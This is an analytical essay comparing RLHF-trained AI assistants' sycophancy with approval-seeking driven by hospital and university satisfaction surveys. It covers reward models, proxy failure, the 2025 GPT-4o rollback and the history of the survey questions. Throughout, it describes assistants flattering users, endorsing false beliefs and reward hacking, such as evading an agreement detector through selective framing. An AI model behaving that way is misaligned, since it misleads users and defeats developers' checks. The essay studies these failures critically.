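# Control over the training reward: are AI assistants less vulnerable to approval-seeking than hospitals and universities?

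## Satisfaction surveys, training rewards and the pull toward agreement

A hospital doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a viral infection may later get a rating from the patient who asked for them. An AI assistant is in a similar position when a user says that antibiotics cured their last cold. Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, but if the assistant corrects the user, the user can click a thumbs-down button under the answer. In both cases, the right response is unwelcome to the person who rates it.

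In the United States, hospital payment depends partly on HCAHPS, a patient survey that the federal Medicare agency sets, and many universities consult students' ratings of their teachers when deciding on promotions. Critics say both practices reward pleasing people over telling them the truth. Developers of AI assistants use approval more directly, by turning it into a number and training the assistant to raise it. But developers also control how that number is calculated, and can change it before the next round of training. Whether this makes assistants less vulnerable to the pull toward agreement depends on how the training works and what the developer controls.

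### From text predictor to assistant

An assistant starts out as a language model that developers have trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly of web pages. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If asked for the capital of France, it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Post-training turns the model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard sequence of post-training steps, as used for OpenAI's assistant InstructGPT.

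Training begins with the model learning to imitate good responses to sample requests. People wrote about 13,000 of these for InstructGPT, but other models now write many such responses.

Human raters then say which answers they prefer, because it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and gave them written instructions. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors had not sent in the requests themselves, so they had to work out from the text what the customer wanted. Lambert points out that the top-ranked answer only has to beat the alternatives, and sometimes all the answers are wrong.

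The later stage of training needs scores for far more answers than people could rate, so developers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people would prefer:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

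Two answers with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of two points about 88%. The fitting doesn't measure whether answers are true. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with whoever wrote the request, agreement will raise the score, even if no one intended it to. The data may contain this tendency, but human preferences don't always teach flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the pressure as localized, with its size and even its direction depending on whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is, what the topic is and how the developer collected the ratings.

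The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward signal, the number that training aims to increase. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 requests, with no further human ratings. Training an assistant this way, on a reward learned from human preferences, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

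Developers usually hold the process back with a penalty for straying from the model they started with, since an assistant that does nothing but chase the score will end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

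The first term is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of the assistant in training, $\pi$, have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The number $\beta$ is the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the harder training pushes toward a high score. (Many texts, including Ouyang and colleagues, put $\beta$ in front of the penalty instead, so that a larger value there means less pressure.)

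In the ideal case, this goal has an exact solution: training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In a made-up example, the starting model corrects the user with the cold 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. The trained assistant then agrees about 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 65% at $\beta = 2$. If the reward model instead scores correction one point higher, the same training lowers agreement to about 8% at $\beta = 1$.

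Developers have expanded this sequence considerably since 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several reward signals instead of one, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the assistant behaves. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer and supply the reward without human preferences. According to Lambert, some recent recipes train several specialist models and then transfer their skills into one. Developers also repeat the sequence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF in commercial products as an ongoing process, in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

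User signals from ordinary use, such as thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers and return visits, are another source of data. Companies look at these signals in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare what the users do. Some companies also train on them, while others only use them to compare models. This difference matters for the comparison with hospitals because a thumbs-down used in training comes from the person who disliked the answer, whereas InstructGPT's raters were third parties whom no one had corrected.

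### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy in an AI assistant means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In everyday use, the word implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace it to a classical idea of calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human agent. When applied to assistants, the term describes only their behavior and leaves open whether they have motives.

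Earlier definitions of sycophancy, listed in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), range from repeating back the answer a user prefers to favoring the user's beliefs over the truth. Agreement alone isn't enough to identify sycophancy, since users are often right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that must all hold. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the answer must shift toward that cue, and the shift must do real damage to the answer's integrity, for instance by leaving a false premise standing, hiding uncertainty or omitting a correction the user needed.

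In the example of the user with the cold, an assistant that names a suitable antibiotic meets all three conditions, even if every fact it gives about the drug is true. An assistant that sympathizes and then explains that colds are viral does not, because sympathy doesn't make its answer less accurate. An assistant that changes its answer after the user reports a lab test showing a bacterial infection doesn't meet them all either, because it is responding to evidence. Much the same rule applies to the doctor. A doctor who writes the prescription because the patient insisted has given up candor, which is the readiness to say what is accurate and needed when it is unwelcome.

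Shapira and colleagues measure how often an assistant endorses a false belief that the user has signaled, which is narrower and easier to count. This leaves out errors the assistant would have made anyway, which are failures of competence. It also leaves out a lot that Li and colleagues would include, such as undeserved praise for a business plan. An assistant can therefore score low on this measure and still flatter users a lot.

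### Ratings as proxy measures

A proxy measure is a score that people use in place of the thing they want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives test scores for education and step counts for health as examples. A satisfaction rating is also a proxy for good care, and a reward model's score is a proxy for a good answer.

People use proxies because the goal itself is hard to measure. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) attributes the gap between proxy and goal to limits of time and resources. Evaluators need a score before the long-term outcomes are known, and they can ask only a limited number of questions. Patients leaving hospital can say whether the doctor listened to them, but they generally don't know whether the antibiotic they hoped for would have helped.

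An imperfect score can be a good guide, at least until people's rewards depend on it. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that one mechanism causes failures in fields as different as education, machine learning and ecology. Whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. This is a general form of Goodhart's law, the observation that measures lose their value when they become targets. They note that the failure is often only partial.

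The harm from maximizing one good at the expense of another depends on the starting point, as an example from Neth shows. Happiness and beauty count equally and compete for a limited budget. Someone who has 3 units of each and then maximizes happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so their total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Someone who starts with 2 units of each ends up slightly better off, because their total rises from 4 to about 4.25. If we read approval for happiness and candor for beauty, the example fits surveys and training rewards reasonably well. Approval is worth something in itself, since patients should feel that someone listened. The harm from chasing it depends on how much candor there was to lose and whether anything stops candor from falling to zero.

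### Four parts of control over a measure

Control over a measure has at least four parts, and an organization can have some of them without the others. Saying that a developer "controls the reward" while a hospital has to accept its survey does not distinguish between these parts.

- *Who writes the questions.* For a survey this is literal. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is the instructions that tell raters what makes one answer better than another. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT had raters consider truthfulness and possible harm as well as what the customer had asked for. A thumbs-down button comes with no such instructions, so a click may mean that the answer was wrong, or rude, or simply disappointing.
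- *Who answers them.* Patients rate hospitals and students rate teachers. Developers can choose between hired raters, specialists, other AI models and the users themselves. Lambert mentions an open question here, which is whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.
- *How much the score counts.* A survey that affects neither pay nor promotion exerts little pull, however badly its questions are written. In training, two settings matter: the weight of one reward signal relative to the others, and the overall optimization pressure $\beta$.
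- *What other measures stand beside it.* A hospital can look at infection rates along with patients' ratings, and a developer can test whether answers are true. Such a measure can enter the reward, or it can stay outside as a held-out check, which developers use to judge a model and never to train it.

### What "less vulnerable" would mean

Being able to rewrite a reward does not guarantee a better result. An arrangement is less vulnerable to approval-seeking if behavior drifts less from candor, someone discovers the drift sooner, correction follows faster, and people suffer less harm in the meantime.

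Measuring drift requires a baseline. For an assistant, this can be the starting model, before anyone trained it on approval, but for a doctor it is what the same doctor would have said with no rating to come, which is much harder to observe. The approval score does little to shorten the time between a change in behavior and its discovery. If agreeable answers earn more thumbs-up clicks, growing sycophancy will look like an improvement on that score, and only another measure or an attentive person will reveal the problem.

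A developer's advantage is easiest to see in how quickly it can correct a fault. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of an update in April 2025, while changing the habits of a hospital's doctors takes longer. But the harm depends on how many people receive bad advice and what they do with it, as well as on how long the fault lasts. A doctor who has become too agreeable affects one list of patients, while a new version of a popular assistant can reach all of its users within a day or two. A fault that the developer fixes in a week could therefore do more damage than one that a hospital leaves uncorrected for a year.

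## Three answers to whether control over the reward protects assistants

A developer's ability to correct faults quickly matters only if the corrections work and the developer wants to make them. AI researchers disagree about both, and their arguments support three answers. Control over the reward may protect assistants, it may only let developers swap one proxy for another, or it may do little good because the companies that have it earn money from approval. These researchers all write about AI, so each comparison with hospitals and universities is a reconstruction from their claims.

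### Developers can change what causes the problem

The optimistic argument runs as follows:

- Training makes an assistant more sycophantic only if the reward favors agreement with users' false beliefs.
- Developers decide what goes into the reward and how much each part counts.
- They can change the reward so that training no longer increases this kind of agreement, and still keep most of the other benefits of training.
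- Hospitals and universities have no comparable power over their surveys, or over how doctors and lecturers respond to them.
- So assistants are less vulnerable to approval-seeking.

Shapira and colleagues supply the mathematics behind the opening premise. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Idealized training, which weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, changes the rate of agreement by

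$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where both parts refer to the answers that the starting model would give. The bottom part is always positive, so the covariance alone determines the direction. Agreement rises if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones, and falls if they tend to have smaller weights. More optimization pressure can amplify a bias in the reward, but it can't create one. The starting model matters too, because if it almost never agrees with a particular error, training has very little agreement to amplify.

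The best evidence for the claim that developers control the reward is OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update. The company believes its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the update weakened this signal's influence. If so, a reward can suppress sycophancy as well as produce it. But this was an early assessment of a release that combined several changes, and OpenAI didn't explain what the primary signal measured.

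Shapira and colleagues also prove that subtracting a suitable agreement penalty from the reward can stop training from making an assistant more sycophantic. Of all the possible assistants that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting model, exactly one is closest to the assistant that ordinary training would have produced, and training with this penalty leads to it. The penalty leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model already had.

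No one in this debate has argued for the comparison with hospitals and universities. The best support for it comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares the rewards of AI systems with contracts between people. Employees have aims of their own, so a contract has to give them reasons to put the employer's aims first. An AI system has, at least in principle, only the goal its designer sets. A new bonus scheme gives a doctor one more thing to weigh against habit, conscience and convenience, while retraining changes the assistant's behavior directly. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a system trained on a flawed reward can still end up in conflict with its designer, because it pursues the reward as written.

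### Each correction is another proxy

A developer has to detect agreement before penalizing it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, because users often only hint at what they believe and assistants can endorse a belief through selective framing. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and training against it may teach the assistant to exploit the systematic ones. Suppose a developer penalizes answers that confirm that antibiotics cured the user's cold. The assistant could stop confirming this and instead explain how to ask a doctor for the same antibiotic next time. A detector for endorsements might not flag this answer, but the user would still believe that antibiotics work on colds.

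The general argument is this:

- Developers can't put candor itself into a reward. They can only reward things that they know how to measure.
- A penalty, a checker or a test measures something narrower than candor.
- Training favors any answer that satisfies the measure, whether or not the answer is candid.
- So a developer who corrects the reward has replaced one proxy with another, and the new one can fail in its own way.

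This kind of failure, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, is usually called *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats human ratings, labels from other AI models and automatic checkers as proxies for the intended goal. According to the survey, a higher score typically goes along with better answers early in training, but later stops tracking their quality. The model then learns to look good under evaluation and rarely collapses, so a developer may see a correction work at first and fail later.

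A reward can favor correction on average and still increase agreement under stronger optimization. In a made-up example, every correcting answer scores 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth scores 4 because it is so warmly written. Agreeing answers average only 0.4, so a developer who compares only the averages would miss the problem. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, idealized training at $\beta = 0.25$ lowers this to about 19%, but training at $\beta = 1$ raises it to about 37%, because the exponential weighting gives the few very high scores so much influence. Shapira and colleagues construct a theoretical case of the same kind.

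The sycophancy that a correction misses may matter even more than the mistakes the correction makes. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) classifies sycophancy by whether the assistant caters to the user's claims and opinions or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Most research has looked at open agreement with checkable claims. Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to resist factual pushback may remain highly sycophantic in social and emotional conversations, where training incentives favor sycophancy. One benchmark ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered and another ranked it as the least, because the two measured different behaviors.

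Better labels might not solve this. Ye and colleagues surveyed experts on sycophancy. Nearly all considered it a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviors count. They identified open flattery as sycophantic but didn't reliably recognize sycophancy in softened feedback or a deferential tone. A detector trained on their judgments would probably miss these forms too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalize this worry. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes but can name only $J < L$ of them in the goal they give a machine. Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. If it settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the machine can trade anything left of it for a little more of a named one. If the unnamed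 attributes can fall far enough, the person can end up arbitrarily worse off than at the start. The main condition is, roughly, that gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in another.

The named attributes could include approval but not candor. Adding "does not endorse false claims" would help, but that is only one part of candor. Other parts, such as volunteering bad news, would still be missing from the goal.

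However, the theorem applies to a fixed goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the person can revise the goal at regular intervals, the machine can make them better off, even under pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves in between. This is probably the optimists' best reply, since developers do retrain their models. But in their setup, the person bases each revision on the current state of the world, and a developer who hasn't noticed that candor has fallen has no reason to add it to the goal.

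Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a similar concern after the GPT-4o update. Lowe considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because people don't yet understand all the ways it can go wrong. This advice is compatible with the optimistic argument, since a developer who leaves out the data is using control over the reward. But Lowe's reason applies more widely, because developers can only correct for failures they have thought of or already seen.

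If each correction is another proxy, developers are in much the same position as hospitals. A hospital that starts tracking infection rates as well as patients' ratings has also added a proxy, and must find out what the new one misses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come close to this comparison. They call flawed rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for many of the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, careful drafting costs money, and some things are impossible to verify.

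They also describe a difference that could make assistants *more* vulnerable. Law and culture fill the gaps in contracts between people. A doctor whose bonus depends on ratings is still constrained by malpractice law, colleagues and professional training, none of which the bonus scheme mentions. An assistant may have little else to guide it in situations its reward doesn't cover. Written principles could partly substitute for law and culture, but OpenAI's principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update.

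### The developer profits from approval

Both arguments so far assume a developer who wants candor and may or may not know how to get it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, question whether developers have enough reason to want it. In their experiments on personal conflicts, sycophantic answers made people surer that they were in the right, and people still trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy, because it encourages adoption and engagement. Their argument, extended to control over the reward, looks like this:

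- Users prefer assistants that affirm them, and are more likely to come back to them.
- Developers benefit when more people use their assistants more often.
- Developers decide what the reward contains, and few outsiders can overrule them.
- Companies with this much freedom tend to use it in ways that pay.
- So control over the reward will protect candor only where candor pays, or where someone outside the company can insist on it.

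This is compatible with everything Shapira and colleagues prove. Even if an agreement penalty works perfectly, a company could set it too low or decide not to use it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that the person who revises the goal is the one who suffers if the goal is bad. But with a commercial assistant, the developer revises the reward and the user gets the bad advice.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about what companies tend to do, which experiments on users can't establish. The GPT-4o episode is mixed evidence. OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, which a company interested only in approval would have been slower to do. But it had released the model because of those users' reactions, despite doubts from some of its expert testers.

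Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, expects such pressure to grow. In *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* (DT Next), Hitzig writes that the first advertisements will probably follow the company's principles, which include keeping them from influencing answers. Later versions may not, because advertising gives the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". Hitzig cites Facebook, whose early promises about users' control over their data eroded as it came to depend on advertising. If this is right, the ability to rewrite a reward is also a risk, because a company could use it to weaken a safeguard as easily as to strengthen one.

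Being unable to rewrite HCAHPS could then be an advantage for hospitals. A hospital might profit from easier questions, but the Medicare agency writes the survey. A developer, by contrast, designs its own measure and profits from the behavior the measure rewards. Universities that write their own questionnaires and compete for students look more like developers. The hospitals' advantage has limits, though, because a survey that favors pleasing patients will keep doing so as long as nobody can change it.

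Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require audits of models' behavior before release. Hitzig wants independent oversight with binding authority over how companies use conversations for advertising. Both proposals would leave developers in control of the reward but give outsiders some say over their choices.

### The facts that divide them

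Which of these answers is right depends largely on four factual questions:

- *How fixed are the surveys?* The optimists need hospitals and universities to have much less control than developers do. If a university can rewrite its questionnaire next term, or stop using it in promotion decisions, the developer's advantage comes down to how fast and how thoroughly a change takes effect.

- *Do corrections work when developers use them?* The most useful evidence is about behavior that the correction didn't target. If a penalty for agreeing with false claims also reduces undeserved praise, it has probably done more than satisfy a detector. If the assistant merely switches from open agreement to convenient omissions, the proxy argument gains support. Ye and colleagues note that both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic claim to have reduced sycophancy, but that outsiders still need to establish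 whether it has fallen and which kinds have.

- *Does agreement pay?* Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that users were less satisfied with an assistant that had instructions to put accuracy first than with the same model under its default settings, even though the accurate version held up better under pressure. Making the model more sycophantic than its default didn't earn it significantly better ratings, however. Companies may therefore have a reason to avoid bluntness without having a reason to add more flattery. Ratings after a short session are also only a rough guide to whether people keep using a product or paying for it.

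- *Can outsiders check?* According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes three months after the GPT-4o update, and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Outsiders can still question a released model and count how often it flatters them. But this finds a fault only after it has reached users, and it can't reveal whether the developer has changed the reward or only trained the model to pass the published tests.

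## What hospitals and universities can change about their surveys

Hospital and university surveys are less fixed than the optimistic argument assumes. American hospitals can't change the wording of HCAHPS, but the agency that owns it has revised it several times. Many universities write their own questionnaires. Both kinds of institution also have considerable influence over what happens to a doctor or lecturer with low scores.

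### How patients' answers become money

The HCAHPS patient survey belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. Many hospitals had already surveyed their patients, but they had no national standard for comparing the results. According to CMS's *HCAHPS*, development began in 2002, and the agency responded to well over a thousand public comments before hospitals started using the survey in 2006.

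The version of HCAHPS in use since January 2025 has 32 questions, 22 of them about the care itself. Most of these ask how often something happened, such as how often doctors listened carefully. CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2019) contrasts this wording with asking patients whether they were "satisfied". Asking about frequency gives candid doctors some protection, because a patient who didn't get the antibiotics they wanted can still truthfully answer that the doctor always listened. The overall rating of the hospital, from 0 to 10, offers much less protection, because a patient can lower it for any disappointment.

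Hospitals can't choose which patients answer the survey. According to CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey* (2022), a survey company, or the hospital itself with CMS approval, draws a random sample of adult patients each month and contacts them between 48 hours and six weeks after discharge. CMS then adjusts the scores for each hospital's mix of patients and for the survey method, since people tend to answer more favorably by telephone than by mail.

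For payment, only the most favorable answer to a question counts, so "usually" earns a hospital no more than "never". Payments from October 2026 to September 2027 depend on how patients who left the hospital in 2025 answered questions on six topics. The thresholds come from 2023 results. For communication with doctors, Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) lists a threshold of 77.53% top answers, which is the national median, and a benchmark of 86.29%. A hospital can also earn points by improving on its own earlier result, and CMS uses the larger of the two point totals. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), these points make up as many as 80 of the 100 points in the survey score. The other 20 are for consistency, which gives hospitals an extra reason to improve their results on their weakest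 topic.

The survey score makes up a quarter of a hospital's total score, as do clinical outcomes (mostly deaths), safety (mostly infections) and spending. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the agency withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base payments for Medicare inpatients, then pays the whole sum back out as incentive payments. If a hospital has $100 million in base payments, CMS withholds $2 million, and about $500,000 of that depends on the survey. Communication with doctors accounts for about $67,000, leaving aside the consistency points. These figures are rough because some hospitals get back more than CMS withheld and others less.

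This is a weak financial reason for a hospital to want its doctors to please people, but the scores are also public, and a hospital may care more about its reputation than about $67,000. A regulator can also choose the survey's weight. Maryland runs its own program, and the state's hospital rate commission, HSCRC, has recommended weighting the patient-engagement part of the score at 38%.

### What a hospital may and may not do

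A hospital may not change the wording of the questions, their order or the possible answers, a rule that CMS's *HCAHPS Phone Script (English)* (2024) gives telephone interviewers. It also may not coach patients. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) prohibits staff from wearing buttons marked "Always" or "10", offering rewards for taking part, and showing patients the survey before they go home. A poster reading "Our goal is to always address your needs" also breaks the rules, because it suggests the top answer to patients. If a hospital breaks the rules, CMS may decline to publish its scores and may cut its payments.

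Opting out is expensive too. A hospital that fails to submit the required quality data loses 0.8 percentage points of this year's 2.3% payment increase, according to IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a summary for Illinois hospitals. For the hospital with $100 million in base payments, that's around $800,000, more than the total amount that depends on its survey score.

A hospital can add its own questions to the survey. It could ask, for example, whether the doctor explained why a treatment the patient wanted wouldn't help. CMS doesn't review these questions or receive the answers, so a hospital can measure candor if it wants to, but Medicare won't pay it for the result. Hospitals used to be able to add as many questions as they liked, but CMS's *What's New* (2026) gives the current limit as 12. Long surveys put patients off. The American Hospital Association's *Modernizing the HCAHPS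 Survey* quotes a hospital manager whose added questions brought the questionnaire to ten pages, and whose response rate "just kept dropping and dropping".

Hospitals' most useful freedom is in how they pay doctors. The Medicare formula applies to the hospital as a whole and doesn't require it to pass the incentive on to individual doctors. CMS strongly discourages using the scores to judge individual staff, because the questions are about doctors in general and the sample for any one ward or person is usually too small. This is only advice, so a hospital can tie a doctor's bonus to patient ratings, or drop such a bonus next year, without federal permission. In training terms, the hospital can't edit the reward model, but it sets much of the optimization pressure on its doctors. It can also give them other targets, such as the share of antibiotic prescriptions that meet clinical guidelines.

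So a hospital that blames HCAHPS for its doctors' reluctance to say no should probably look at its own bonus scheme first.

### How the pain questions left the survey

The clearest case of CMS changing the survey because of approval-seeking involves its questions about pain. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, patients originally reported whether they had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did "everything they could" to help. HCAHPS results began to affect payment in October 2012, which gave doctors a small reason to agree when patients asked for opioids. Opioid overdoses were then killing tens of thousands of people a year in the US.

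Doctors and hospitals objected to the survey's pain questions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016) repeats the society's warning that publishing the pain scores may have contributed to greater opioid use. The American Hospital Association's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change, other actions to combat opioid epidemic* (2016) reports that by July 2016 the association had urged CMS to temporarily stop using the questions to set payments while it investigated the problem.

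The evidence for the complaint was thin and consisted largely of clinicians' accounts of feeling pressed to prescribe. When CMS (2016) announced in November that it was removing the pain questions from the payment formula, it said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect". Lee and colleagues (2017), in a research letter in *JAMA*, compared opioid prescribing after surgery in Michigan hospitals with the hospitals' pain scores and found no correlation. This is evidence against the idea that prescribing more opioids raised scores. It doesn't rule out the pressure, because doctors may prescribe in the hope of a better rating even if prescribing doesn't improve ratings. A comparison between hospitals would also miss an effect that was about equally strong at every hospital.

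CMS acted as a precaution, and its fix was partial. AAMC's *CMS Releases OPPS Final Rule* notes that the pain scores would still be published, which is what the anesthesiologists had objected to.

In January 2018 CMS replaced the questions with new ones about whether staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. This seems like a sensible change, since a doctor who refuses opioids and explains why can do well on a question about communication. But within months the agency proposed dropping the new questions too, as Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reported. Some critics thought that even these could push staff to prescribe more, and a presidential commission on the opioid crisis had recommended removal. That autumn Congress passed an opioid law, the SUPPORT Act, which barred Medicare's public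 website from using answers about pain communication from 2018 or 2019, according to HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018). CMS (2018) confirmed in November that it would remove the questions, and patients who left the hospital from October 2019 onward no longer saw any questions about pain.

The process took more than three years from the first proposal, and Congress was involved by the end. Hospitals lobbied throughout but made none of the decisions. The correction also had a drawback, which is that the survey no longer covers pain. A hospital that leaves its patients in avoidable pain now loses points only if they give it lower scores on something else, such as the overall rating. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about this kind of omission.

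### Ten years for a new questionnaire

The latest revision was not prompted by an emergency and has moved more slowly. In 2018 five hospital associations interviewed patient-experience managers at 27 hospitals and health systems, and all of them thought the survey needed improvement. The national response rate had fallen from 33% in 2008 to 26% in 2017. In the resulting report, the American Hospital Association and its partners asked above all for an online version and a shorter survey.

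CMS began its own review in 2019. It held focus groups with recent patients, convened an expert panel in 2020 and tested new questions and survey methods at 46 hospitals in 2021. The changes then went through two years of federal rulemaking, with public comment, and took effect for patients discharged from January 2025. Hospitals got their online version, but not a shorter survey. CMS removed five questions and added eight, bringing the total from 29 back to 32. The new topics are care coordination, how restful the hospital is, and information about symptoms to watch for after discharge.

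CMS published the first results from the new questionnaire in the autumn of 2026, but the new topics don't affect payment yet. According to CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024), they will count from fiscal year 2030, which begins in October 2029. Until then, CMS is paying hospitals based on the six topics that the revision didn't change. The delay is partly due to the payment formula, which awards points by comparison with results from two years earlier, and a new question has no earlier results. The change will have taken about ten years from the start of the review to the first payment based on the new topics.

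### Universities that changed their own forms

Universities have no equivalent of CMS. In the United States and Canada, a university generally writes its own form and decides how promotion committees use the results. But where lecturers have a union, the collective agreement may govern how ratings enter promotion decisions. Custom also discourages change. A committee that has compared average ratings for twenty years has a reason to keep the same scale, and so does a lecturer halfway to tenure whose ratings have been good.

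Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, argued with its faculty association over student ratings for years. In June 2018 an arbitrator, William Kaplan, ruled that the university must not use the ratings to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. He accepted expert evidence that average student ratings are a poor measure of how well someone teaches and that a lecturer's personal characteristics can bias them. He still considered students good witnesses to their own experience, including whether a lecturer was clear or available, and the survey stayed in use with less weight.

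In 2019 the University of Oregon replaced numerical ratings with a Student Experience Survey, in which students mark elements of the teaching as helpful to their learning or as needing improvement, and add comments. Reviewers read the answers together with peer reviews and the lecturer's own account of the course. At the University of Southern California, the provost announced in 2018 that student ratings would no longer be used to measure teaching in promotion decisions. The university turned to peer review instead, and students kept filling in the forms as feedback for lecturers.

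These cases somewhat weaken the premise that institutions are stuck. A university whose leaders and faculty agree can make a change in about a year that takes CMS most of a decade. If they don't agree, an outsider can force the change, as happened at Ryerson. It is less clear whether the replacements are better. Peer review is also a proxy, and colleagues who will one day review each other have reasons to be kind.

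### How badly the ratings mislead

A slow survey does little harm if it measures roughly the right thing. The evidence that surveys do so is less favorable for student ratings than for patient ratings.

Strong evidence on student ratings comes from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same syllabus and exams. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) followed more than 10,000 students there from introductory courses into the required follow-on courses. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings. But in mathematics and science, professors who raised grades in the introductory course tended to have students who did worse later. Probably some professors taught to the exam while others taught the subject more deeply, and students gave the first group better ratings.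 The effects were modest, and a military academy isn't a typical university. Still, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where students were also assigned at random. The teachers who did most for students' later performance got lower ratings.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled simpler studies, in which several teachers take different sections of one course and all the students sit the same exam. A well-known 1981 analysis had found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results, which would mean that ratings account for about 18% of the differences in learning between sections. Uttl and colleagues argued that small studies had inflated this number, because a large correlation can easily arise by chance when there are only a handful of sections, and journals are more likely to publish it. After correcting for this, they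 found that ratings accounted for at most 1%. However, Carrell and West's results show that an exam at the end of the same course is itself a poor guide to what students will be able to do later.

Critics of patient surveys most often cite *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012), which used a national survey of nearly 52,000 American adults who rated the doctors they had seen over the past year. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, about 9% higher spending on health care and a 26% higher risk of death in the years that followed, after adjustment for health and income.

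The study can't show that agreeable doctors cause deaths. People who are seriously ill see their doctors more often, may be more grateful to them and are more likely to die, and statistical adjustment can only account for the illness that the survey recorded. Xu and colleagues (2015) went back to the same national survey and found that people's reports about their care changed a good deal from one year to the next, so a single rating can't reliably explain deaths years later. Other research suggests the opposite link, including a review of 55 studies by Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), which found that better patient experience mostly went together with safer and more effective care.

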